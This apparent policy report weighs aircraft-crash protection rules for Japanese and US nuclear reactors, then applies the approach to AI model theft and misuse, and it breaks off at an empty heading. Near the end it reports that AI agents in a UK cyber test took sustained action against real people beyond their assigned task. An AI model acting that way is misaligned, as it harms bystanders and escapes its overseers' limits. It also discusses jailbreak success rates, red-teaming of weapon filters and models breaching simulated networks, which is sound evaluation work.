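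Chairman Shinsuke Yamanaka said this was "not a simple extension", according to JAIF, Japan's nuclear industry association. He argued that a rule nobody can meet does not work as a rule. The record partly supports him. If the later starting date had applied from the beginning, nine of the twelve completed facilities would have been on time and the other three one or two months late.

For the reactors still waiting, though, it extends the deadline. Onagawa 2 would have had to stop in December 2026 but can now run without the facility until December 2029. The NRA had just refused that three-year extension. Shimane 2 gains about 16 months and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 about 19.

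The NRA received 152 comments on the change and replied to them in its secretariat's *Results of the Public Consultation and Amendment of the Rules* (2026). Many asked why a plant should run without a facility that the rules require. The NRA answered that the facility is a backup, and that plants already had the necessary functions without it because they had acquired mobile pumps and generators for severe accidents after Fukushima.

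This answer works better for accidents than for attacks, because mobile equipment has to be driven into place and connected, and parts of the site could burn for hours after an airliner crash. One commenter pointed out that the rule requires distance between the facility and the reactor building so that one of them survives. During the grace period, only the reactor building exists. Another commenter thought attackers might choose those years, since the deadlines are public.

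Unions and other commenters on the industry's side wanted a separate deadline for each plant, citing shortages of skilled workers, limits on overtime and the difficulty of building something whose details are secret. The NRA replied that a grace period has to be fair and that it could not foresee each owner's circumstances.

The NRA adopted the change on 26 August, and it took effect on 11 September 2026. It does not help Tokai 2 and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 7, whose deadlines had already passed. The NRA argued that giving them a second grace period would discourage owners from building early. That is sensible, but giving Onagawa 2 more time less than four months before its deadline may also discourage early building.

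Kashiwazaki-Kariwa belongs to Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), the owner of Fukushima Daiichi. Neither unit 6 nor unit 7 has the backup facility. Unit 6 began commercial operation in April 2026 and generated just over a billion kilowatt-hours in October. Unit 7 is not allowed to run because its deadline passed in October 2025. An attack on unit 6 would be far more dangerous, because its fuel is producing much more heat than the fuel in unit 7, which has been shut down since 2011.

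TEPCO had planned to finish unit 7's facility in August 2029. On 26 November 2026 it announced that it would revise the schedule for both units, partly because some of the concrete was uneven (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026, *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Anti-Terrorism Facility Schedule to Be Revised*). It gave no new dates, but the Turkish news site Haberler (2026) put the delay to unit 7 at more than a year. Unit 6 may have trouble too, because its provisional completion date was September 2031, five months after even the extended deadline.

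### Frequency, aircraft and durability

| | Aircraft | How the regulator classes the crash | Plants covered | What must survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (2009) | Large airliner | Beyond design basis | New | Core cooling or containment, and spent fuel cooling or pool |
| EPR, original design (1990s) | Military fighter | Design basis, as an accident | New | Buildings that the fighter could hit |
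| Finland | Small for accidents, large for attacks | Attack beyond design basis | New | Enough to keep doses within a limit |
| WENRA (2013) | Commercial airliner | Special case with realistic analysis | New | Shutdown, core and spent fuel cooling, confinement |
| Japan (2013) | Large aircraft | Severe accident backup | New and operating | Separate equipment to protect the containment |

None of the requirements for deliberate crashes depends on an estimated attack rate. The contrast with accidental crashes is clearest in WENRA's report, which covers both. It lets designers screen out accidental crashes and other external hazards below a set frequency, but excludes malicious acts from that procedure. The regulators still make rough judgements of likelihood. Canada's categories mention likelihood explicitly, and the NRA would probably not allow five years without protection if it expected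 an attack soon.

The main change in the assumed aircraft came after 2001, when regulators went from a fighter to an airliner. They did this by adding a new kind of event while keeping the accidental crash. Designers therefore had a stable requirement for long periods, but regulators made a major change only after a catastrophe. Britain's fixed review date is a modest improvement, and the US rule has no equivalent.

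Requirements for new plants are easier to keep than requirements for old ones. WENRA's position is still in place after 13 years, and no operating plant has had to shut down because of it. The NRA has kept Article 42 but moved its deadline twice, both times because owners could not meet it. The US rule may lapse in 2027 even though it covers only new designs. How long a rule lasts is also a poor measure of how much protection it provides. Despite its delays, Japan's rule has put separate, protected equipment at twelve existing reactors.

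## Weighing a known cost against an unquantified benefit

In 2009 the NRC estimated the cost of the aircraft impact rule but did not quantify the damage it might prevent. In 2026 the agency revisited the comparison and concluded that the rule was probably no longer worth the cost.

### The 2009 estimate

The largest cost was engineers' time. NRC staff assumed that an applicant would need 24 staff-months to assess the crash and work the results into the design. With four 40-hour weeks in a month and a rate of $105 an hour, that comes to

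$$24 \times 4 \times 40 \times \$105 = \$403{,}200,$$

which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rounded to $400,000. An applicant new to safeguards information would also spend about $13,000 setting up a programme to protect it and $1,200 on a secure container, for a total of about $415,000. After that, the applicant only had to keep the records, which the staff put at three hours a year.

The agency expected to spend $125,000 on each review and inspection. It added $500,000 for writing guidance and $6,000 for training.

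The staff then had to guess how many applicants would come forward over 20 years, and assumed twelve: eight with new designs, one renewing an existing certification, two applying to build and operate plants, and one seeking a licence to manufacture reactors. They discounted later costs at two standard rates, so $415,000 spent in year 20 counted as about $110,000 at 7 percent and $230,000 at 3 percent.

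| | At 7 percent | At 3 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | $3.4 million | $4.2 million |
| NRC | $1.5 million | $1.8 million |
| Total | $4.9 million | $6.0 million |

These sums are tiny for an industry in which one reactor costs billions, partly because the staff counted the hours needed to revise a design but not the cost of building the changes, including concrete, steel and extra pumps. That was a fair approximation for a design that already had thick walls and well-separated equipment, but a poor one for the AP1000, where even a small share of a year's delay would have cost far more than $6 million.

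Two other assumptions kept the total down. The staff thought anyone was unlikely to alter a protective feature after certification, so they included no cost for checking such changes. Westinghouse's engineers later had to consider the aircraft assessment with every design change. The staff also thought nobody was likely to apply for a construction permit or a new operating licence in the next 20 years. Companies were then using the newer combined licence, which covers both construction and operation. Since 2009, however, the NRC has received several applications for construction permits.

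The staff said they could describe the rule's benefits only in words. They listed lower risks to the public, workers and property, better security, and "improvements in knowledge", which they named as the key benefit. That emphasis made sense for the 2007 proposal, which required designers to study the crash but set no firm pass criteria. It understates the benefits of the final rule, which a design can fail. Elsewhere in the same document, the NRC called the assessment and the resulting features a "substantial increase in overall protection" that justified their cost.

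Nobody commented on the draft cost analysis. At $415,000 a design, there was little to argue about.

### Break-even analysis

A regulator can compare a cost with a benefit without knowing how often attacks happen. It calculates how likely an attack would have to be for the requirement to pay for itself, then asks whether the real likelihood could plausibly be that high. This is a break-even analysis. If a requirement costs $C$ per plant and would prevent a loss of $L$, the break-even probability over the plant's lifetime is

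$$p^* = \frac{C}{L}.$$

If a large release of radioactivity would cause a loss of $10 billion and the rule costs $415,000, the rule pays for itself when the chance of such a loss is above 0.004 percent, or about 1 in 24,000. If the plant also needs stronger walls and separate cooling equipment, and the cost is $100 million (an illustrative figure, not an NRC estimate), the break-even probability is 1 percent.

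This assumes that the protective features always prevent the loss. In practice they lower the chance that an attack causes it. If $\Delta q$ is the size of that reduction, then the break-even probability of an attack is

$$p^* = \frac{C}{\Delta q \times L}.$$

In the earlier example of an airliner hitting a plant, moving one set of pumps cut the chance of a large release from 2 percent to 0.4 percent. The reduction is 1.6 percentage points, so each attack would do $160 million less damage on average.

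| Cost per plant | Features always prevent the loss | Features cut its chance from 2% to 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| $415,000 | 0.004% | 0.26% |
| $100 million | 1% | 63% |

At a cost of $415,000, the rule is easy to defend. Even on the less favourable estimate, it breaks even if each plant has a 0.26 percent chance of being attacked over a 60-year life, or about one airliner attack every 230 years on a fleet of 100 reactors. At $100 million, the case depends on how much the features help. If they help a lot, the rule breaks even at a 1 percent chance per plant, or about one attack on the whole fleet during its lifetime, which is debatable. If they help little, the chance would have to be 63 percent, meaning that attackers would probably hit any given plant, which is implausible.

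The record of attacks could not settle the debatable case, because even a century without an attack, the hypothetical used earlier, would be consistent with a chance of attack of up to 1.7 percent per plant over 60 years.

The result also depends on the size and timing of the loss. The Fukushima Daiichi accident cost well over ten times the $10 billion assumed here, and a loss of $100 billion would divide every figure in the table by ten. Discounting raises them. If the attack came 30 years after the plant was built, a $10 billion loss would count as $4.1 billion at a 3 percent discount rate or $1.3 billion at 7 percent, and the 1 percent threshold would rise to 2.4 or 7.6 percent. It would rise further if attackers deterred by the stronger plant hit another one instead.

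A break-even figure is therefore not enough to make the decision, but it does show that the cost of the features and their effect on the damage matter as much as the attack rate. Engineers can estimate the cost and the effect. The NRC included no break-even calculation in the 2009 rule or in the April 2026 rule.

### The sunset proposal

On 9 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14270, "Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy". It directed ten federal agencies to put expiry dates on their energy regulations by 30 September that year, according to a letter from several states published by the California Attorney General. An agency can extend a date after asking the public about the regulation's costs and benefits. Otherwise, the regulation lapses.

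The order exempts "regulatory permitting regimes authorized by statute". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that most of its regulations were outside the order's scope, either for that reason or because it needs them to protect the public. On 3 December 2025, it nevertheless published a list of a few that it considered unnecessary.

Most of these rules were unused or redundant. They included a fast-track hearing procedure that nobody had ever used, site reviews last held in the 1970s, standards for a kind of drug-testing facility that no plant still uses, and record-keeping requirements that repeated other rules. The aircraft impact rule, by contrast, still applied to anyone designing a new reactor, and NRC inspectors had used it to find errors in three reactor designs.

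The NRC also said that the aircraft impact rule was part of its permitting regime, so the order did not require the agency to include it in the sunset rule. The NRC chose to add it, though the agency may be right that it "lacks any discretion" over whether to issue a sunset rule.

The NRC used a procedure for uncontroversial changes, under which a rule takes effect automatically unless someone raises a significant objection. The public had until 2 January to object. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance was generally supportive of the plan and suggested changes to two provisions unrelated to aircraft. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government, also supported the plan in *Advocacy Comments on NRC's Sunset Rule*, but urged the NRC to illustrate the benefits of dropping the regulations.

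Six submissions objected to removing the aircraft impact rule. Two came from state agencies in Nevada and New York, and one from Jason Schwartz of the Institute for Policy Integrity, a New York University centre that specialises in cost-benefit analysis. Fred Schofer, Barry Quigley and Stewart Schneider wrote as private citizens. One of the two NRC staff members named as contacts for the 2009 rule was also called Stewart Schneider and may well be the same person, though the NRC does not say so.

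The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) withdrew the aircraft provision on 8 January and let the rest of the list go ahead. On the same day, the agency announced that Ho Nieh had become its chair (Nuclear News, *NRC updates*, 2026).

### The return of the proposal

The reprieve lasted three months. On 26 March the commissioners voted to adopt Part 53, the new licensing route for advanced reactors, and the NRC published it four days later, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. The agency had removed the aircraft requirement from the final text, so a developer that uses Part 53 does not have to do an aircraft impact assessment, whatever happens to the older rule.

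On 8 April the NRC reissued the sunset provision for applicants using the older licensing routes, with replies to the six objectors. It agreed at least in part with most of what they said:

- In December it had given no details to support its statement that the cost would not be justified.
- It could not remove the rule without a formal cost-benefit analysis.
- The mitigation rule has a different objective, because it concerns the response to damage and the aircraft impact rule concerns design.
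- Without the aircraft impact rule, some owners could alter the features that protect their plants from a crash under less specific rules.
- Part 53 had not been final when the NRC cited it in December as a reason to drop the rule.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission nevertheless decided that the objections did not justify a material change. In response to the point about cost-benefit analysis, it said that it was only adding an expiry date, and that it would do a full analysis and ask for comments before removing the rule.

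The text the NRC adopted is weaker than that promise. Under the new paragraph (d), the aircraft impact rule "shall cease to have effect" on 8 April 2027 unless the NRC extends it, and the agency must consider public views on costs and benefits before granting an extension. Read literally, paragraph (d) doesn't require consultation if the NRC simply lets the rule lapse. The rule would then end without the analysis, and objectors would have only the explanation published with the rule to rely on.

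The promise also came too late for Part 53, since the agency had dropped the requirement there nine days earlier.

An extension can last at most five years, though the NRC may grant more than one. Developing and licensing a reactor can easily take longer than that, so designers might not know whether the rule would still apply when they finished, even though the agency justified firm criteria in 2009 on the grounds that they would provide stability. The expiry date already creates uncertainty. A company that expects its permit after April 2027 has little reason to start an assessment now, but if the NRC extends the rule at the last moment, the company may have to change a nearly finished design.

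### Whether adequate protection needs the rule

The NRC's main legal argument is that the aircraft impact rule is a safety enhancement. Jeremy Groom, acting director of its Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, said the agency had viewed the rule as "a safety enhancement but not a safety necessity" (quoted in *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule*, Nuclear News, 2026).

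This correctly describes the 2009 decision and explains why the agency is allowed to repeal the rule, but it is not a reason to repeal it. In 2009, the NRC thought the rule was worth having even though it was not necessary for adequate protection.

One commenter argued that the public would no longer have adequate protection without the rule. The NRC replied that it did not generally need to address the question, because it had not based the rule on adequate protection. That reply works for the large water-cooled reactors that the agency had in mind in 2009, because it had studied crashes into such plants and concluded that emergency measures were enough. But the NRC now says that many new reactors may lack a containment like theirs. If so, the finding about emergency measures depends partly on a structure that the new plants will not have. The agency may be able to show that the new designs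 are safe enough for other reasons, such as a smaller or slower radioactive release, but it has to show this rather than carry over the 2009 classification.

### Overlap with other rules

In December 2025 the NRC called the aircraft impact rule "outdated and duplicative". It wrote in April that regulations issued since 2009 require applicants to address aircraft hazards inside and outside the design basis.

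Most of the overlap predates 2019, when the NRC moved the mitigation rule to its current place at 10 CFR 50.155(b)(2). The agency said at the time that it intended no substantive change. The original version dates from March 2009, three months before the aircraft impact rule. The NRC knew about the overlap then and described the two rules as "complementary in scope and objective". Some commenters argued instead that 50.155 concerns only natural disasters, which the NRC correctly denied.

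The siting rules in Part 100, which the NRC also cites, are older still and cover only accidental crashes.

Part 53 is new, and its comprehensive risk assessment could reveal many of the weaknesses that a crash would expose, such as a single room containing the cables for two sets of pumps. But Part 53 applies only to applicants who choose it, and they could complete the assessment without considering a deliberate crash, because nobody has an estimate of how often one would occur.

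The NRC's use of Part 53 is also partly circular. It cites the removal of the aircraft requirement from Part 53 to illustrate the thinking behind the sunset rule, but its reasons for that removal are largely those it gives for the sunset rule.

### Airline security

The NRC wrote in April that airport security and stronger cockpit doors had made a deliberate crash "significantly less likely" since 2009. This brings back likelihood, which the agency deliberately left out when it wrote the rule.

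In principle, the NRC can reasonably consider how likely an attack is, because it needs at least a rough idea of likelihood to weigh the rule's costs. It should be able to take account of a decline in the threat as well as an increase.

The Commission was already citing stronger cockpit doors and better passenger screening in December 2002, when it refused to study an attack on the proposed fuel store in Utah, so those improvements cannot explain why a rule that was worthwhile in 2009 no longer is. Groom told Nuclear News that the extreme scenarios were not what they had been "20-plus years ago", which compares today with the years just after the September 11 attacks, not with 2009. Security may well have improved since 2009 too, but the NRC does not describe any specific improvement or estimate its effect.

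The NRC also doesn't give the likelihood of an attack before or after the fall it describes, and whether the features are worth their cost depends on those levels. Suppose the chance of an attack on a plant over its lifetime was 5 percent in 2009 and has fallen by nine-tenths to 0.5 percent. In the table above, a $415,000 assessment would still pay for itself, even with features that cut the chance of a release only from 2 percent to 0.4 percent. A $100 million set of features that always prevented the loss would have paid for itself at 5 percent but not at 0.5 percent. If the chance had instead fallen from 0.5 to 0.05 percent, those features would not have been worth buying before or after the fall.

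In 2002 the Commission said that it could not calculate the probability of an attack. If that is still true, the NRC can reasonably say that attacks have become harder, but it cannot show that the change is large enough to justify reversing its decision.

### The cost for small reactors

The NRC's best argument is that newer reactor designs may be more expensive to protect. In 2009 nearly everyone expected companies to build large water-cooled plants with thick containments, which already resist aircraft, so the main expense was proving that they did. Many developers now propose small modular reactors, with parts made in a factory, or reactors cooled by something other than water. The NRC says some of these designs may not need a similar containment because they are much less likely to release radioactivity with any force. In that case, it says, adding protection against aircraft would cost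 "substantially" more than it estimated in 2009.

If a wall that can stop an airliner costs $20 million, it adds about $18 per kilowatt to the cost of a 1,100-megawatt reactor but $400 per kilowatt to the cost of a 50-megawatt one. A small reactor needs a smaller wall, but the wall still has to be thick because it must stop the same aircraft.

However, a plant without a strong containment also has more to gain from the rule. All figures in the following comparison of three reactors are invented. The large reactor already resists most crashes. One small reactor is fragile, and the other would release little radioactive material even if an aircraft broke in. Protection costs $20 million for each.

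| | Loss from a release | Chance of release after a crash, before and after | Break-even chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large reactor | $10 billion | 2% to 0.4% | 12.5% |
| Fragile small reactor | $1 billion | 50% to 5% | 4.4% |
| Robust small reactor | $1 billion | 5% to 2% | 67% |

The money is best spent on the fragile small reactor, even though a release from it would do a tenth as much damage. It is largely wasted on the robust one. Whether the money is well spent depends on how likely the reactor is to release radioactivity after a crash, not just on its size or lack of a containment. The aircraft impact assessment would show that likelihood.

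The NRC argues that smaller sites and more reliance on passive safety partly make up for the missing containment. Passive systems cool a reactor through natural processes such as gravity and air circulation, so they keep working when pumps and operators fail. This is an advantage if a crash cuts off the electricity, but it helps less if the aircraft breaks the tank or blocks the air duct that the system depends on. Evidence that a reactor is unlikely to release radioactivity after a pipe break does not show that it would survive a crash.

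Groom also told Nuclear News that the enhancement was no longer worth its cost because of the "cumulative effect" on so many companies designing reactors. The NRC likewise lists the new applications for construction permits among the assumptions that have changed. More applicants raise the total cost, but they also mean more protected plants. If ten times as many companies each spend $415,000 on plants that are equally worth protecting, the costs and benefits both rise tenfold. The benefits may even grow relative to the costs, since plants of the same design can share one assessment. The number of applicants would weaken the case for the rule only if most of them never built anything, or if each had to spend more than the NRC assumed in 2009. The second possibility depends on the cost for small reactors, for which the NRC has published no figure.

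None of this applies to new designs for large water-cooled reactors, where the 2009 reasoning still holds. The NRC could therefore have kept the rule for large reactors and changed it for small ones. It could have exempted designs whose worst release would do little harm beyond the site. Or, for small reactors, it could have returned to something like the 2007 proposal, requiring designers to assess the crash but letting them leave out impractical features. That would have kept the assessment, which is cheap and produces the improvement in knowledge that the NRC once called the rule's key benefit, and dropped the part that might cost $100 million. The agency discussed neither option in April.

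### Plants that already comply

The NRC says that letting the aircraft impact rule lapse will not affect plants already operating, because protection against aircraft is part of the basis on which it licensed them. The walls and pumps that provide this protection will still be there in 2027, but the rule also controls later changes to them. If it lapses, some owners would instead follow 10 CFR 50.59, the general procedure for changing a plant without asking the NRC first.

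The agency agreed with a commenter about this but considered 50.59 an adequate safeguard, because an owner still has to evaluate how a change affects safety. But the general procedure asks, among other things, whether a change makes an accident or an equipment failure more than minimally more likely. Replacing a fire door that matters only after an aircraft crash with an ordinary door might do neither. The owner could then make the change, leaving the plant less able to survive an attack even though its accident analysis stayed the same.

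### The missing analysis and the summer proposals

As of early December 2026, the NRC does not appear to have published the promised cost-benefit analysis or asked for comments on it. It has four months left, which is enough time if it moves quickly. It allowed 30 days for comments on the sunset rule and 45 for its much larger licensing proposal in July. The law firm Morgan Lewis warns in *NRC Moves to (Again) Sunset Aircraft Impact Assessment Rule* that comment periods on forthcoming proposals may be substantially shorter than the NRC's usual practice.

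A useful analysis would need what the 2009 one lacked, especially the cost of physical changes to a few real small designs. The NRC could ask developers for those figures. It could also publish the break-even probability for each design without revealing where a plant is weak. Readers could then judge whether an attack is likely enough to justify the cost.

The July proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, shows that the agency can put numbers on large changes when it wants to. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the package would save the industry and the agency $1.86 billion before discounting. According to Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Most Comprehensive Modernization of Reactor Licensing in Decades* (2026), it would update requirements at virtually every stage of a plant's life. The summary of its major provisions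 does not mention the aircraft impact rule. It would, however, change some of the regulations that the NRC says will take the rule's place:

- Some reactors could use simpler siting rules under Part 100, with the study of outside hazards scaled to the reactor. Accidental aircraft crashes are one of those hazards.
- Under 50.59, owners could use numerical risk results to show that a change does not make an accident or equipment failure more than minimally more likely. A risk assessment that gives deliberate crashes no frequency would show no increase in risk from removing a feature that matters only in such a crash.
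- The new frequency-based definitions would leave out a deliberate crash unless a regulation specifically named it.

Without the aircraft impact rule, the mitigation rule would still require plans for large fires and explosions, so regulation would still cover some effects of a crash. But no regulation would require designers to consider a deliberate crash while they are still planning the walls and cable routes. The NRC plans to publish the final licensing package in December 2026, about four months before the aircraft impact rule is due to lapse. It would therefore settle how to sort events before deciding whether to keep the rule.

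## Using the same approach for attacks on AI systems and their misuse

A rule like 10 CFR 50.150 might address two kinds of deliberate harm involving AI. A thief could copy a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with enough computing power can use to run the model. A user could also misuse the developer's product, such as by getting help with a cyberattack. Theft is more like an aircraft attack on a reactor because the developer has a specific asset to protect, whereas in misuse the attacker is a customer and the victims are elsewhere.

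Catastrophic attacks on AI systems and catastrophic misuse of them are as hard to predict as airliner attacks on reactors. A regulator could assume that the attack or misuse happens and set requirements for the outcome, but only if the regulator can describe the event in a way that stays valid for as long as the system is in use. The regulator also has to name what must survive, and engineers need a tested way to predict whether it will.

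### Rules that already name attackers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to control "systemic risks", which include help with weapons and large-scale cyberattacks. Developers can comply by signing a voluntary code published by the European Commission. The relevant chapter of the three is the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025).

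To protect a model from theft, its developer must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. The Code lists protections, such as encrypting stored weights, but a developer can use others that achieve the same objective. The Security Goal resembles the NRC's design basis threat more than the aircraft impact rule, except that the developer, rather than the regulator, describes the attacker. A developer could therefore choose an attacker it already knows it can stop. The Code limits this by requiring the goal to reflect what the model can do, and the developer must report the goal to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models.

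Safeguards against misuse must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The appendices, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, require testers to get at least as much out of a model as the relevant misusers could. If the scenario involves a trained chemist, testing the model with a beginner's questions is not enough.

The Code requires developers to estimate the probability of harm, but the estimate can be a word such as "unlikely". Developers judge whether a risk is acceptable mainly by using tiers that they define in terms of what the model can do. They must also leave a safety margin in case tests are weak, the model later improves or safeguards fail. The aircraft impact rule requires no margin, so the Code is stricter on this point, although it doesn't set the margin's size.

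Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's own safety framework, describes attackers by their skill, staff and money:

| What the model can do | Attackers the developer should consider |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams with basic technical training, such as a science degree |
| Replace the scarce experts needed for new weapons of this kind | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
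| Automate the work of large research teams in key fields | Users backed by leading states, and insiders up to the chief executive |

In each case, the developer should make "a strong argument" that these people would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The policy does not quantify "significantly", much as the NRC set no minimum probability of passing. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them alone. It expects to meet the first recommendation but offers no guarantee against "continually adaptive attackers".

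Earlier versions of the policy listed the controls that each level of capability required. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid for future models and prefers to specify what a developer must argue. The NRC did the opposite in 2009, when it replaced a flexible duty with firm criteria.

OpenAI's framework describes what a model can do rather than who might attack. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. According to SecurityWeek, this meant adding safeguards before release. OpenAI did not have to estimate how many users wanted to attack anyone.

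### The case for risk thresholds

Some writers want AI rules to limit risk directly. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung give the example of limiting how much a system may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. They consider this more principled than limiting capabilities, because people care about capabilities mainly for the harm they could do. A 2025 paper by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues adapts probabilistic risk assessment from the nuclear and aerospace industries for use on AI.

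These are good reasons to think about risk when choosing a capability limit, but using a risk limit to approve a model is harder. Suppose that 100 people a year try to cause a catastrophe and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. A model that makes each of them ten times as likely to succeed raises the yearly risk from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. If only one person a year tries, the risk rises from 0.001 percent to 0.01 percent.

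A limit of 0.5 percent a year would block the model in the first case and allow it in the second, so the decision would depend on the developer's guess about how many people want to cause a catastrophe. Koessler and her co-authors accept that risk estimates are not yet reliable enough. They recommend basing decisions mainly on capability thresholds and using risk thresholds to help set them.

Risk limits are more promising for common misuse such as fraud, because a developer can search its own records for attempts and see whether they are rising.

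### Describing the attack

An engineer can calculate the force an airliner would exert on a wall from its known mass and limited speed. A hacking team's budget is much less useful for predicting what the team will do. Two teams with the same money and skills may find different weaknesses, and the developer may have missed only one of those weaknesses. A regulator can specify how much effort the attacker makes, but it can't derive a standard attack from that effort the way the NRC derived a force curve.

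The security a developer needs also depends heavily on which attackers it plans for. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders compromised by a state, from the security standard it was then using. It reasoned that the main weapons threat came from large numbers of users, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. Its 2026 recommendations for models that can automate research cover every insider. Both positions are defensible. Anthropic's choice is public, unlike the NRC's choice of aircraft.

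For misuse, a specification would also need to limit the number of attempts. An airliner can hit a building only once, but a user whose request the model refuses can try again. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra declined 91.5 percent of attempts to get past its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, as SecurityWeek reported. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

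$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

| Attempts declined | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 41% | 99.5% | Nearly 100% |
| 91.5% | 8.5% | 59% | Nearly 100% |
| 99.9% (invented) | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

Real attempts are not independent. A developer can suspend a user after a few failures, which lowers the chance of eventual success, and a determined user learns from each failure, which raises it. Still, a safeguard that usually stops a single attempt may fail at least once in a hundred, so a pass mark is of little use unless the rule also specifies how long the attacker keeps trying.

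### How quickly the description goes out of date

The NRC has used the same general description of an airliner since 2009, but a description of an AI-assisted hacker may become outdated in less than a year.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has them attack simulated company networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

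AISI then built harder networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Its builders had also analysed the likely threats and reviewed its security design, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

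*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. AISI put the median cost of a run at $168. The institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). The test's designers therefore misjudged how long it would stay difficult, and a regulator writing a fixed specification would have to make the same kind of judgement.

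AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the result does not show that these models could break into any company. Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model had a 39 percent success rate on hard challenges, compared with 17 percent for its predecessor. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. The best-protected targets may therefore resist attack for some time, but a specification based on the tools of April 2026 would have been badly out of date by December.

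These tools also become widely available. In 2025, open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in AISI's internal tests of cyber skills. Later AISI tests found a smaller gap, but AISI warned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the most recent advances. If they do, an ordinary criminal could have, next year, the abilities that a regulator assigns to a well-funded team today.

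AI rules deal with this through frequent updates. The EU Code requires an updated report on a developer's most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if events undermine the case that a model is safe. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting said they wanted the Commission to review the chapter itself regularly, for example every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026.

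Frequent revision keeps a specification current but makes it easier to weaken. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The current version drops that commitment, on the grounds that if a careful developer pauses alone, careless ones may take the lead. That may be true, but a company should not be the only one to decide when to relax its obligations. A regulator could update its assumptions about the attacker's tools every six months but require a slower, public procedure to change what the developer has to protect.

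### What has to survive

For theft of a model's weights, the function to preserve is clear, because an attacker either has a working copy or doesn't. A failure can be harder to detect than in a reactor, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged.

Misuse has no equivalent of a cooled core, because the same answer about a virus may help a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. A model that refused everything would be safe but useless, whereas nobody has a good reason to want radioactivity released from a containment building. The Code encourages developers to reduce biological risks without "unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters, but it must then decide whom to trust.

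A regulator can instead ask how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do, which requires a baseline. If developers compare each model with last year's, small increases could each pass but add up to a large one. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. A fixed date prevents the standard from drifting, though the comparison will become more artificial as people forget how to work without newer tools.

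The benefit also depends on other developers. A stronger reactor protects the people living near it even if other plants are weak, but a user whom one model refuses can switch to another, just as an attacker can choose the easier of two sites. The Code's rules on theft follow the same logic, exempting developers from its security measures for any model less capable than one already available for download. Guarding a weaker model makes little sense when thieves can get a better one free, but the exemption means that when one company publishes its weights, another may no longer have to protect its own.

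### Predicting whether safeguards will hold

AI developers have nothing like the formula for the force of an aircraft crash. They mostly rely on red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards and report what they find. If the testers find nothing, the safeguards may be strong, or the testers may have missed something.

A company can judge its testers by comparing their results with those of outsiders. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding at least as many serious weaknesses in its filters against chemical and biological weapons as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people to find them. It built an automated system and compared its results with those of bounties that ran on its biological weapons filters from April to September. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

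This is useful evidence that Anthropic can now find, without outside help, what hundreds of paid amateurs and professionals can find. But the company judged the comparison itself, and a state-backed team may do better than either group. In a test closer to the blind IRIS exercise, several teams would predict how long a safeguard would last, and an independent group would then attack it. The prediction errors would show how large a safety margin a developer needs.

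Testing AI can also cause harm outside the laboratory. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond their assigned task. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as an attacker. It paused its riskiest tests, then restricted internet access and began monitoring the tests as they ran. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume. The restrictions are necessary, but they may make the tests less like a real attack.

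### An illustrative clause

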